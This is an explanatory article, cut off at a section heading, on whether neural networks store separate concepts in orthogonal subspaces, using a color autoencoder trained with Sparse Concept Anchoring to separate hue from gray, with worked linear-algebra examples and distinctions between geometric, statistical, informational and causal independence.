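# Orthogonal subspaces for separate concepts, and the test case of chromatic and achromatic color

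## Representation spaces, subspaces and the two parts of a color

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a color, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Many researchers suspect that a network represents different kinds of information in different directions of the space those lists form. If two kinds lie at right angles to each other, it should be possible to erase one without changing the other. Color is a convenient test case because simple arithmetic can split a color into two parts, a gray and the difference between the color and that gray.

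### Activations, directions and right angles

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one input. If a layer computes three numbers, each activation is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. A layer of a large language model computes thousands, so its activations are points in a space of thousands of dimensions, where the same arithmetic works. A layer's representation space is the space of all its possible activations. An activation is also a vector, which has a direction and can be drawn as an arrow from the origin (the point where every number is zero) to the activation's point.

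The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues. An early hint came from the vectors that language networks assign to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction encodes gender across the vocabulary. A trained layer has many such directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each activation as lying at different distances along thousands of them, with the activation for a cat far along the directions for both furriness and pointy ears.

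Here is how "how far along" works, in an invented example. Take a layer of three numbers that stores the sentiment of a sentence along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its tense along v = (0.8, −0.6, 0). Both arrows have length 1. For some sentence the layer computes the activation a = (2, 1, 5). The dot product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results:

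a · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2

So the activation extends 2 units along the sentiment direction. The same calculation for tense gives a · v = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The dot product of the two directions is u · v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are by definition orthogonal, or at right angles.

The projection of a onto u is the part of a that lies along u, which is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it from a leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The component along u (sentiment) is now 0, while the component along v (tense) is still 1.

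Suppose the layer had instead stored tense along t = (1, 0, 0), about 53 degrees from u. Subtracting the sentiment component would then lower the reading along t from 2 to 0.8, unintentionally removing most of the tense reading.

Some concepts need more than one direction. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, and Engels and colleagues argued that language models arrange them in a circle, which requires a plane. Lee and colleagues list this work among the counterexamples to the strongest form of the hypothesis. Hue is also circular, since red shades through yellow, green, blue and magenta back to red. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one has a dot product of zero with every vector in the other.

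This condition is stricter than the everyday sense of "at right angles." A wall and a floor meet at a right angle, but they are not orthogonal subspaces, because they share a line, and an arrow along that line lies in both and is not at right angles to itself. Two planes can be orthogonal subspaces only in four or more dimensions. In four dimensions, for example, the plane of all vectors of the form (p, q, 0, 0) is orthogonal to the plane of all vectors of the form (0, 0, r, s), because the dot product of any vector in one with any vector in the other is zero.

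A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. Researchers generally suppose that a language model has far more concepts than dimensions, so, as *How to track your tangent space* (2026) notes, one can ask only for dot products close to zero. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the related superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the extra features as overlapping directions. A network that handles only colors doesn't face this shortage of dimensions, which is part of its appeal as a test case but also a reason for caution in applying its lessons to other networks.

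### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the input into an activation at a middle layer, called the bottleneck, and its decoder turns that activation into a reconstruction of the input. The representation space at the bottleneck is called the latent space. The decoder receives only the bottleneck activation, so all its information about a particular input must be in those few numbers. This makes the bottleneck a good place to intervene. We can change the activation there, run the decoder and see which parts of the output no longer match the input.

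Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, built autoencoders of this kind for single colors. The version that matters most here takes in three numbers, passes them through a hidden layer of 16 units, and arrives at a bottleneck of four. The decoder is the mirror image. Before the decoder gets the four numbers, the network divides them by the length of the vector they form, so that every latent activation has length 1:

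ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The bottleneck has four dimensions, one more than the input, whereas a textbook bottleneck is narrower than the input to force compression. But the vectors in it have a fixed length, which removes one degree of freedom and confines them to the three-dimensional surface of a sphere in four-dimensional space. The network therefore has about as many degrees of freedom as colors need. The aim was to control where colors go on that sphere.

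To score an output, one compares it with the input number by number. If x is the true color and y the reconstruction, each with a red, a green and a blue channel, the mean squared error is

MSE = ⅓ [(x_r − y_r)² + (x_g − y_g)² + (x_b − y_b)²]

When each channel runs from 0 to 1, a perfect copy has a mean squared error of 0, and white in place of black has an error of 1. If the decoder outputs middle gray, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for pure red, (1, 0, 0), every channel is off by 0.5 and the error is 0.25.

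### The gray part and the chromatic part

Screens make colors by mixing red, green and blue light, and RGB coordinates give the amount of each. These colors fill a cube, with black at (0, 0, 0), white at (1, 1, 1), and the grays on the diagonal between them, where the three channels are equal.

Any color x splits into a piece along that diagonal and a remainder:

x = m(1, 1, 1) + c

Here m is the mean of the three channels, and c is what is left after subtracting m from each of them, so the entries of c add up to zero. Their sum is the dot product of c with (1, 1, 1), so c lies in the plane orthogonal to the line of grays, and m(1, 1, 1) is the projection of the color onto that line. The University of Auckland's *CBIR*, a text on retrieving images by their content, describes the same layout, with intensity as the main axis and a "chrominance plane" orthogonal to it.

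For red, m = 1/3 and

(1, 0, 0) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) + (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)

Pure red therefore contains a rather dark gray, while its opposite, cyan, contains a light one. Cyan is (0, 1, 1), with m = 2/3 and c = (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is red's chromatic part with every sign flipped.

Discarding c entirely turns red into the gray (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with a mean squared error of 2/9, or about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for middle gray. No other gray has a lower error, because projecting red onto the line of grays gives the nearest point on that line.

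A color's achromatic information is where it lies between black and white, and its chromatic information is what distinguishes it from gray, its hue and how vivid it is. The two can vary separately over much of the cube. For example, a dark red, (0.5, 0, 0), and a pink, (1, 0.5, 0.5), have the same c, (1/3, −1/6, −1/6), and differ only in their grays, which are 1/6 and 2/3. The two cannot vary separately everywhere. Pure red is the only color in the cube with its chromatic part, so that chromatic part can occur only with a gray of 1/3.

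### Hue, saturation and several kinds of brightness

The HSV system, used in computer graphics, describes a color by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle around the gray axis, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Value is the largest of the three channels. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest channels, divided by the largest. A gray has saturation 0 and no hue, because it lies on the axis and so has no angle around it.

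The dark red above has saturation 1, as high as pure red, while the pink, which has the same chromatic part, has saturation 0.5. Fraser and Wielopolski avoid this difference by multiplying saturation by value, and they call the product vibrancy. The largest channel cancels, so vibrancy is the largest channel minus the smallest. It is 1 for pure red, 0.5 for both the dark red and the pink, and 0 for any gray. In their experiments, they use the label "vibrant" for colors near the top of this scale, which are both saturated and bright.

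"Bright" is the awkward word. HSV value is one definition of it and the mean m is another. A related system, HSL, uses lightness, which is halfway between the largest and the smallest channel. Television engineers use luma, a weighted sum in which green counts most and blue least. All of them agree about grays and disagree about nearly everything else:

| Color | RGB | Mean | HSL lightness | HSV value | Luma (older TV standard) |
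|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Middle gray | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Red can therefore be exactly as bright as white or a third as bright, depending on the definition. These definitions are easy to confuse. The University of Auckland text, for example, treats HSV as the same thing as HSI and gives HSI's formula for brightness, which is the mean. Hanbury and Serra, in *A 3D-polar Coordinate Colour Representation Suitable for Image Analysis*, argue that many of these systems, including HSV, come from computer graphics and are poorly suited to analyzing images. None of the four columns accurately measures how light a color looks to a person. Fraser and Wielopolski note that they make no claim about human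 perception.

How an experimenter defines a concept can decide whether they find it inside a network. Lee and colleagues recount a case from the board game Othello, in which Nanda and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear readouts, on the activations of a network that had learned from game records. Probes that classified the discs as black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. The activations encoded the state of the board, but in terms the first probes did not use. Similarly, anyone who looks for "brightness" in a color network has to specify which definition of brightness they used, whether or not they find it.

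### The claim about grays

Fraser and Wielopolski trained the autoencoder, with its four latent dimensions, using an added penalty that drew a small sample of vibrant colors into the first two dimensions. No penalty constrained where grays went. In their notebook for an early run, *Experiment 2.7*, they predicted that removing the first two dimensions would cause high error for vibrant colors and low error for unsaturated ones. The results roughly matched this prediction, and Fraser and Wielopolski concluded that the network had organized vibrant information in the chosen plane, "with achromatic information occupying orthogonal dimensions", meaning the third and fourth.

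Color stands in here for the concepts a developer might want to control in a language model. The developer might want to remove a dangerous capability, or turn one trait up or down, without damaging the model's other abilities. For that, it helps to know in advance where the model represents a concept and that it represents nothing else there. The stated aim of z0u's *SCA2*, a follow-up project on transformers (the type of network behind language models), is removal with "predictable efficacy and bounded side-effects".

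Arithmetic makes gray and chroma orthogonal in the RGB cube. The claim is about orthogonality in latent space, and no theorem says that the first implies the second, because the encoder can bend and stretch the cube. Vivid red and vivid yellow show how the two can differ. To the extent that the penalty worked, both colors lie almost entirely in the first two of the four latent dimensions. Yet red has a gray part of 1/3 and yellow has one of 2/3, and the decoder reproduces both colors correctly, so it must be working out their gray parts from the hue plane. "Achromatic information" in the claim could mean where gray inputs lie in latent space or the gray part of every color, and a network can keep the first in the orthogonal dimensions without keeping the second there.

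## Four meanings of "independent", and why right angles do not settle the matter

Researchers who write that a network holds two concepts "independently" may mean that the two subspaces are at right angles. They may also mean that knowing the coordinates in one subspace gives you no information about the coordinates in the other, that nobody could read the first concept from the second subspace, or that changing the first subspace doesn't affect what the network does with the second concept. These four claims are easy to confuse. For instance, *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) describes a cosine of zero between two representations as "complete independence", but it means only that the two representations are at right angles, and the other three claims don't follow from that.

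### The four claims

Take two subspaces, A and B, and two concepts, a and b, that a researcher has assigned to them. Write z for an activation, and z_A and z_B for its projections onto the two subspaces. The geometric claim is that

u · v = 0 for every u in A and every v in B.

Two lines are orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them is zero. That cosine is the dot product of their directions divided by the product of the directions' lengths. Larger subspaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the angle between the two unit vectors, one from each subspace, that have the largest dot product. Each later angle comes from the same search, restricted to vectors at right angles to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The subspaces are orthogonal only if every principal angle is 90 degrees. The wall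 and floor from earlier have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so they are not orthogonal subspaces.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) averages the squared cosines of these angles into an overlap score, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces, 1 for identical ones, and 0.5 for the wall and the floor. For ten-dimensional subspaces of language models, the score was about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 between political leaning and depression, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. The paper describes these overlaps as low. They are low compared with 1, but high compared with the score for two random ten-dimensional subspaces. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, that score would average 10/4,096, or about 0.002. Real activations don't spread evenly over all those dimensions, so a fair baseline would be higher.

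The statistical claim is that

P(z_A, z_B) = P(z_A) P(z_B),

so that learning an activation's coordinates in A doesn't change the odds for its coordinates in B. These probabilities run over a set of inputs. The same network can satisfy the claim on one collection of photographs and violate it on another, with no change to its weights.

The informational claim is that

I(a ; z_B) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, no decoder of any kind can guess a from z_B better than it could without z_B. Leakage is information about a concept that a decoder can still read outside the subspace assigned to that concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) works with the hypothesis that one linear subspace contains all of the information about a concept, and labels everything orthogonal to it the "non-concept subspace".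 The label goes further than the hypothesis, because a network can store the same fact twice, with all of it in A and a second copy in B.

The causal claim is that

P(b | z + u) = P(b | z) for every u in A,

where P(b | z) is the probability that the network's output shows b when the activation is z. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this condition for a single direction, under the name causal selectivity. It depends on what the later layers do with the activation, which appears in none of the other three formulas. A cross-effect is any change in behavior that depends on b when someone alters A.

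If z_A determines the value of a, then statistical independence rules out leakage of a into B, because anything in z_B that revealed a would also reveal something about z_A. Apart from this, none of these claims implies another, as small examples show.

### Orthogonal but dependent

The latent activations of the color autoencoder have four coordinates and length 1, so

z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² = 1.

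Call the first two coordinates the hue plane and the last two the gray plane. These planes were orthogonal before training began, so the geometric claim about them needs no experiment. Now let h be the length of an activation's part in the hue plane, and g the length of its part in the gray plane. Then

h² = 1 − g²,

and anyone who knows g also knows h.

Suppose the network puts vivid colors in the hue plane and grays in the gray plane, as Fraser and Wielopolski concluded. A vivid red might be at (1, 0, 0, 0) and a middle gray at (0, 0, 1, 0), with a muted red between them at (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). The gray part, which is the last two coordinates, has length 0 for the vivid red, 0.8 for the muted red and 1 for the gray, so its length reveals how vivid the color is. It doesn't reveal the hue, since a muted green could also have length 0.8. But vividness is part of chromatic information, so the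 gray plane still contains some chromatic information. The length becomes a more reliable measure of vividness as the network separates vivid colors from grays more cleanly.

A researcher could easily miss this dependence. If the activations are spread evenly over the sphere, every point with z₃ = 0.5 has a mirror image with z₃ = −0.5 and the same h, so z₃ and h are uncorrelated. A linear probe therefore can't detect vividness from the gray plane, but a decoder that can square its inputs can recover it perfectly.

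The constraint matters less for small subspaces when the whole space is larger. If points are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the correlation between the squares of any two coordinates is −1/(d − 1), which is −0.33 in four dimensions and about −0.0002 in 4,096. But in any number of dimensions, the length of a point's component in a subspace exactly determines the length of its component in the full orthogonal complement.

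The fixed length can also produce a cross-effect. Deleting the hue part of the muted red leaves (0, 0, 0.8, 0). If the deletion happens before the step that divides each activation by its length, the decoder receives (0, 0, 1, 0), the activation for middle gray. A change to the hue plane alone has then raised the gray coordinate from 0.8 to 1. The division also destroys the clue about vividness, since every length is 1 again. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that in language models too, orthogonality alone does not imply independence under intervention.

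Orthogonal directions can also carry dependent variables because the concepts they represent tend to occur together in the world. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) proved that in three or more dimensions, orthogonality between a linear classifier's weights and a concept's direction is not equivalent to statistical independence between the classifier's output and the concept. If most furry animals in a set of photographs have pointy ears, an output that depends only on furriness will also track pointy ears, whatever the angle between the two directions.

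Part of the confusion arises because statisticians also use "orthogonal" to describe uncorrelated variables. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, study word vectors that become orthogonal after one projects out some other vectors, as "eggplant" and "tomato" might after one projects out "vegetable". They note that the same operation on random variables gives partial correlation, a standard statistical measure. If the variables jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, zero correlation implies independence, so a right angle settles the statistical claim in that special case. But that right angle is between variables, not between directions in representation space.

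### Independent at 45 degrees

For the converse, toss two fair coins and record each result as +1 or −1. Call the results s and t. Let a network with two-dimensional activations write s along (1, 0) and t along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away:

z = s(1, 0) + t(1, 1) = (s + t, t)

The two variables are statistically independent, because the tosses are. A later layer can recover both, since the weights (1, −1) give (s + t) − t = s and the weights (0, 1) give t.

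They are also causally independent. Moving the activation along (1, 0) changes the reading of s but not of t, because (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. Moving it along (1, 1) changes the reading of t but not of s, because (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Changing s doesn't affect the reading of t because the direction that carries s is at a right angle to the weights that read t, whatever the angle between the two carrying directions. In the earlier sentiment and tense example, removing sentiment damaged the tense reading at 53 degrees because the reader used tense's own direction as its weights.

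Researchers usually have to estimate directions from data, and correlations between concepts in that data can tilt the estimates. Suppose two concepts have the true directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is present in 80 percent of the images that contain the other and 20 percent of the images that don't. A common way to estimate a concept's direction is to subtract the mean activation of images without the concept from the mean activation of images with it. This gives (1, 0.6) for the first concept and (0.6, 1) for the second. The cosine between these estimates is 0.88, so two directions at right angles appear to be 28 degrees apart.

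Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, address this by estimating all the directions at once, in a regression that accounts for the other labeled concepts. They trained small networks on top of a frozen model that represents images and text in a shared space, and measured the typical cosine between 256 concept directions. Switching from mean differences to the regression reduced it from 0.171 to 0.111. They also added up the directions of ten attributes of an image and tested whether the sum picked out that image among 278. With the regression directions, the right image ranked in the top five 57.5 percent of the time. Replacing those directions with the closest exactly orthogonal set raised this to 65.7 percent. But training the networks to separate the concepts raised it to 72.8 percent, even though the typical cosine was 0.057 instead of 0. Zhou and Gerych suggest that orthogonal axes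 cannot fully cancel overlap that remains in the embeddings.

### An angle depends on the inner product

The coin network gives the same outputs as a network that represents s and t at right angles. This second network writes s along (1, 0) and t along (0, 1), and its next layer reads the two coordinates directly. We can convert it into the coin network by multiplying every activation by the 2 × 2 matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which turns (x, y) into (x + y, y), and building the inverse of M, which turns (x, y) into (x − y, y), into the weights of the next layer.

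M leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between the two directions drops from 90 degrees to 45. An activation of (2, 3) becomes (5, 3), and the next layer turns it back into (2, 3). The output stays the same for every input, so two networks can behave identically and have different angles between the same two concepts.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the last layer of a language model has this freedom. The model turns a context x into a vector λ(x), has a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). If you multiply every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the transpose of its inverse, every dot product λ · γ stays the same, and so does every probability. The training objective depends only on the probabilities,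 so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary Euclidean dot product between two word vectors over another inner product (the rule that defines lengths and angles).

Park and colleagues choose the inner product by meaning instead. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, as the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, whereas English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. To estimate one without listing every concept, they assume that separable concepts are independent in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they choose the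 simplest:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together.

The same recipe works on the activations of the coin network. Their covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The inverse turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), so the new inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is

(1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0.

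Under this rule, the two directions are at right angles after all.

The definition makes separable concepts orthogonal, but the converse need not hold. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same covariance adjustment and treats near-zero values as a sign of approximate separability. That inference needs separate evidence, and there is reason to doubt it. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that the adjustment can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that the orthogonality Park and colleagues reported appears "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't.

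The dot product between an activation and the weights applied to it stays the same under every such change of coordinates. Park and colleagues' theorem about interventions depends on this dot product. Adding a concept's context direction to λ(x) raises the odds of that concept and leaves the odds of any concept separable from it constant, because the added direction has a dot product of zero with the other concept's word direction.

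The color autoencoder has less freedom of this kind. Its latent activations must have Euclidean length 1, so they lie on a sphere, which M would stretch into an ellipsoid. Only rotations and reflections preserve the sphere, and they also preserve angles. The Euclidean right angle is therefore less arbitrary there, although the decoder's weights can still point in any direction.

### When training produces right angles

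Since the training objective doesn't favor Euclidean angles, it is surprising that unrelated concepts in language models often turn out nearly orthogonal in the Euclidean sense. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation, using a simplified model of next-word prediction. In their model, each word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. Let g₁ and g₀ be the vectors of two words that differ only in concept i, and let f(x) be the vector of the context x. The log-odds of the first word over the second are

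f(x) · (g₁ − g₀).

Now let x′ be a context that supplies one more fact, the value of a concept j that has no connection to i, direct or indirect. The extra fact shouldn't change the odds. So if the network has learned the true probabilities,

(f(x′) − f(x)) · (g₁ − g₀) = 0.

The context direction for j is orthogonal to the word direction for i.

This right angle is again between something written and something that reads it. To get a right angle between the word directions of i and j, Jiang and colleagues must also assume that each concept's context direction matches its word direction. They argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, pushes the two together, and prove this for a simplified part of the training problem with specially chosen starting vectors. The theorem also assumes that every combination of concepts has a nonzero probability and that the training data cover every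 combination and every context.

They acknowledge that these conditions can fail in real language models, and Lee and colleagues add that the theory applies only to the last layer. The simulations raise a bigger problem for inferring independence from angles, because the simulated networks, given enough dimensions, tended to learn nearly orthogonal directions even for statistically connected concepts.

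Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derive right angles from a different requirement, that a reader trained on some combinations of concepts should work on all of them. The coin network fails this requirement. If a linear reader is trained to tell s = +1 from s = −1 without the combination s = −1, t = +1, its training activations are (2, 1) and (0, −1) for s = +1, and (−2, −1) for s = −1. On data like this, gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, here the vertical line where the first coordinate is −1. The omitted activation, (0, 1), falls on the wrong side. If the network represented s and t at right angles, the four activations would form a square, and a reader trained on three corners would classify the fourth correctly.

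Uselis and colleagues prove a general version for yes-or-no concepts. If readers trained on any permitted set of examples classify every combination correctly, and give the same probabilities whichever set they learned from, then each embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, with the directions of change for different concepts at right angles. Pretrained image encoders partly have this structure. The average cosine between their directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder, and sums of one part per concept accounted for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variation.

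### Right angles by chance

Two directions chosen at random in d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that one direction is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096, where a typical pair of directions is within a degree of a right angle.

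*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). About one random pair in nine comes within 5 degrees of a right angle in four dimensions, while practically every pair does in 4,096 dimensions.

A near-zero cosine in a large model is therefore weak evidence that training has separated two concepts, and Lee and colleagues raise this as an objection to earlier reports of orthogonality. But chance doesn't explain everything, because a network's activations don't behave like random directions by default. The untrained encoder's average of 0.32 is far above what random directions would give in a space of hundreds of dimensions. A fairer baseline would be the angles between random or scrambled concepts in the same network.

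Near-orthogonality also lets a space hold more features than it has dimensions, as superposition requires. The number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another, within a fixed small angle, grows exponentially with the dimension. The exact maximum is generally unknown, and *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives only bounds for 768 dimensions. But features that are not exactly perpendicular interfere with one another. Suppose 100 other features are active at once, at equal strength and in random directions, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A dot product used to read one feature then has an error of typical size √(100/4,096), or about 16 percent of the feature's strength, even though each cosine is typically only about 0.016.

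Superposition can even reverse the expected link between right angles and statistical independence, because overlap does the most harm between features that are often active together and little harm between those that rarely are. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) reports that Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tended to occupy orthogonal dimensions in small trained networks, so a right angle in those networks was a sign of statistical dependence.

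### Which claim an intervention tests

A researcher can test the causal claim by suppressing subspace A, which means subtracting each activation's component in A while the network runs, and then measuring behavior that depends on b. This tests the claim only for that change and the inputs tried. Testing the geometric claim requires only dot products, and testing the statistical claim requires only a sample of activations. Testing the informational claim requires training decoders on the activations, and a failure might only mean that the decoder was too weak.

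A network can pass the causal test and fail the informational one. In the sphere example, the gray plane carries information about vividness, but that need not affect how the decoder reconstructs grays. Pure grays have no component in the hue plane, so suppressing that plane would leave them unchanged.

Causal independence can hold in one direction and fail in the other, whereas geometric and statistical independence are symmetric. Suppose a network writes s along (1, 0) and t along (0, 1), at right angles. One later unit reads s with the weights (1, 0), and another reads t with the weights (1, 1), so it receives s + t. Suppressing the t direction leaves the reading of s intact, but suppressing the s direction changes the reading of t. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would find no cross-effect. Likewise, in the color autoencoder, removing the hue plane and checking the grays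 is a different experiment from removing the gray plane and checking the hues.

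## Placing two kinds of information in separate subspaces during training

Both experiments require knowing which dimensions make up the hue plane. The usual way to find such a subspace is to train the network first and then search its activations. Fraser (2026), in the funding proposal *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, points out that if a network has stored a concept in several redundant directions, a search can find only some of them, and no search can rule that out. With Sparse Concept Anchoring, the researcher instead picks the subspace before training and adds penalties that draw the concept into it. Fraser and Wielopolski released the method in December 2025 and published it in April 2026 in the proceedings of a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

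### The training objective

As before, z is the encoder's output for a color x, ẑ is z divided by its length, and y is the decoder's reconstruction of x from ẑ. Only the direction of z can carry information about the color to the decoder. For example, encoder outputs of (3, 4, 0, 0) and (6, 8, 0, 0) both reach the decoder as (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0).

Training minimizes the sum

L = ‖x − y‖² + λ_sep Ω_sep + Σₖ ℓₖ λₖ Ωₖ

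The first part is the reconstruction error. The second spreads out the latent activations of all colors. The third adds a penalty Ωₖ for each concept k that the researcher wants to place. For each color, ℓₖ is 1 if that penalty applies and 0 if it doesn't. The λs set the weight of each penalty.

The separation penalty compares every pair of activations in a batch of B = 64 colors:

Ω_sep = 1/(B(B − 1)) × Σ (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰, summed over all i ≠ j

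Since every activation has length 1, each dot product is the cosine of an angle. The hundredth power makes the penalty very short-ranged. Two activations 8 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99 and contribute 0.37. At 18 degrees the contribution is about 0.006, and at 26 degrees it is less than 0.00003. (An even power also turns −1 into 1, so the printed formula repels opposite points as strongly as coinciding ones. The code in *Experiment 2.7.1*, the notebook for the published hue-plane run, sets an option called "shift" on this term, which may be there to prevent that.)

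For a concept that fits on a single direction v, such as red, the anchor penalty is 1 minus the cosine:

Ω_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

It is 0 when the activation points along v, 1 at a right angle to v and 2 in the opposite direction. Fraser and Wielopolski set v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red.

Hue needs a plane, so vibrant colors get a subspace penalty instead. It adds up the squares of the coordinates outside the allotted dimensions D:

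Ω_subspace = Σ ẑᵢ², summed over all i not in D

The activation ẑ = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) has length 1, since the squares of its coordinates, 0.49, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01, add up to 1. If D contains the first two dimensions, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. To lower it, training has to shrink the last two coordinates, and the first two must grow to keep the length at 1. The nearest point with no penalty is about (0.81, 0.58, 0, 0), but (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0) also have no penalty. The term puts a color in the plane but doesn't determine its position around the circle, so the order of the hues has to come from the rest of the training.

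Each of these penalties has a repulsive counterpart:

Ω_anti-anchor = max(0, ẑ · v)

Ω_anti-subspace = Σ ẑᵢ², summed over all i in D

The first repulsive term penalizes any activation within 90 degrees of v, and the penalty grows as the activation gets closer to v. The second penalizes any use of the dimensions in D. The example activation would have an anti-subspace penalty of 0.74 for the first two dimensions, since the attractive and repulsive versions add up to 1 on the sphere. The repulsive terms need no labels because they act on every color.

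Fraser and Wielopolski used them in a second design, the "isolated" architecture, which has five latent dimensions and two hidden layers of 10 units on each side. The anchor pulls labeled reds toward the first axis, an anti-subspace term pushes every color off that axis, and an anti-anchor term clears the direction opposite red. The design is meant to reserve the first axis for red, because attraction alone doesn't stop the network from using that axis for something else.

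### Random labels on one color in a thousand

The training set is a grid of 512 colors, with eight evenly spaced levels in each channel. Training runs for about 1,500 steps and draws 96,064 samples from this grid, so each color comes up about 188 times. At each appearance a random draw decides whether the color gets a label. For red, the probability is

p_red = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are the color's three channels. Pure red gets the label 8 percent of the time and an orange, (1, 0.5, 0), 0.8 percent of the time. For vibrant, with saturation s and value v, the probability is

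p_vibrant = 0.01 × (s × v)¹⁰

A fully vivid color gets this label once in 100 appearances. The dark red and the pink from earlier, each with a vibrancy of 0.5, would get it about once in 100,000. Grays, with a vibrancy of 0, never get it.

The labels are binary, so a labeled orange counts as fully red. The same color can also be labeled at one step and unlabeled at the next. On average, 83 of the 96,064 samples carried the red label and 108 carried the vibrant label, and these counts varied by about 10 percent between runs. Fraser and Wielopolski deliberately made the labels this poor to imitate those a developer could expect from crowd workers or an automated classifier on web text.

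The notebook for the hue-plane run differs slightly from the paper in using 0.008 × vibrancy⁸, which produced between 83 and 128 labels per run, with a mean of 102. With this formula, about 60 percent of the labels should go to the 42 grid colors with a vibrancy of exactly 1, and nearly all the rest to colors not far below 1. This difference from the paper is too small to affect the argument about grays.

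### Weights that change during training

The λs change during training. Fraser and Wielopolski wrote a timeline for each one, much as an animator sets keyframes, and adjusted the timelines by hand while watching the latent space evolve. In the simpler runs, separation started at a low weight and faded out over the second half of training, and the concept penalties were strongest in the middle. In the isolated design, the anti-subspace term started strong and dropped almost to zero by step 750, while the anchor took over from around step 200.

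They report that they could find no good fixed weights for any experiment. A short calculation for the isolated design shows one reason this is hard. Let a be the cosine between pure red's activation and its anchor. The anti-subspace penalty, a², applies at every appearance of red, and the anchor penalty, 1 − a, only at the 8 percent with a label. Ignoring reconstruction, the average penalty is

0.08 λ_anchor (1 − a) + λ_anti a²

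which is lowest at a = 0.04 λ_anchor/λ_anti. With equal weights, red would end up almost at a right angle to its own anchor. Holding it on the anchor would take a ratio of at least 25 to 1, and repulsion that weak might never clear the axis in the first place. A schedule can clear the axis first and then move red in.

The need for hand-tuned schedules is a drawback. The isolated design had three scheduled penalties with ten keyframes in total, and a language model with dozens of placed concepts would have many more. The authors think this is tractable, and later work, described below, suggests that at least some of the schedules are unnecessary.

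### Nothing pushes the grays out

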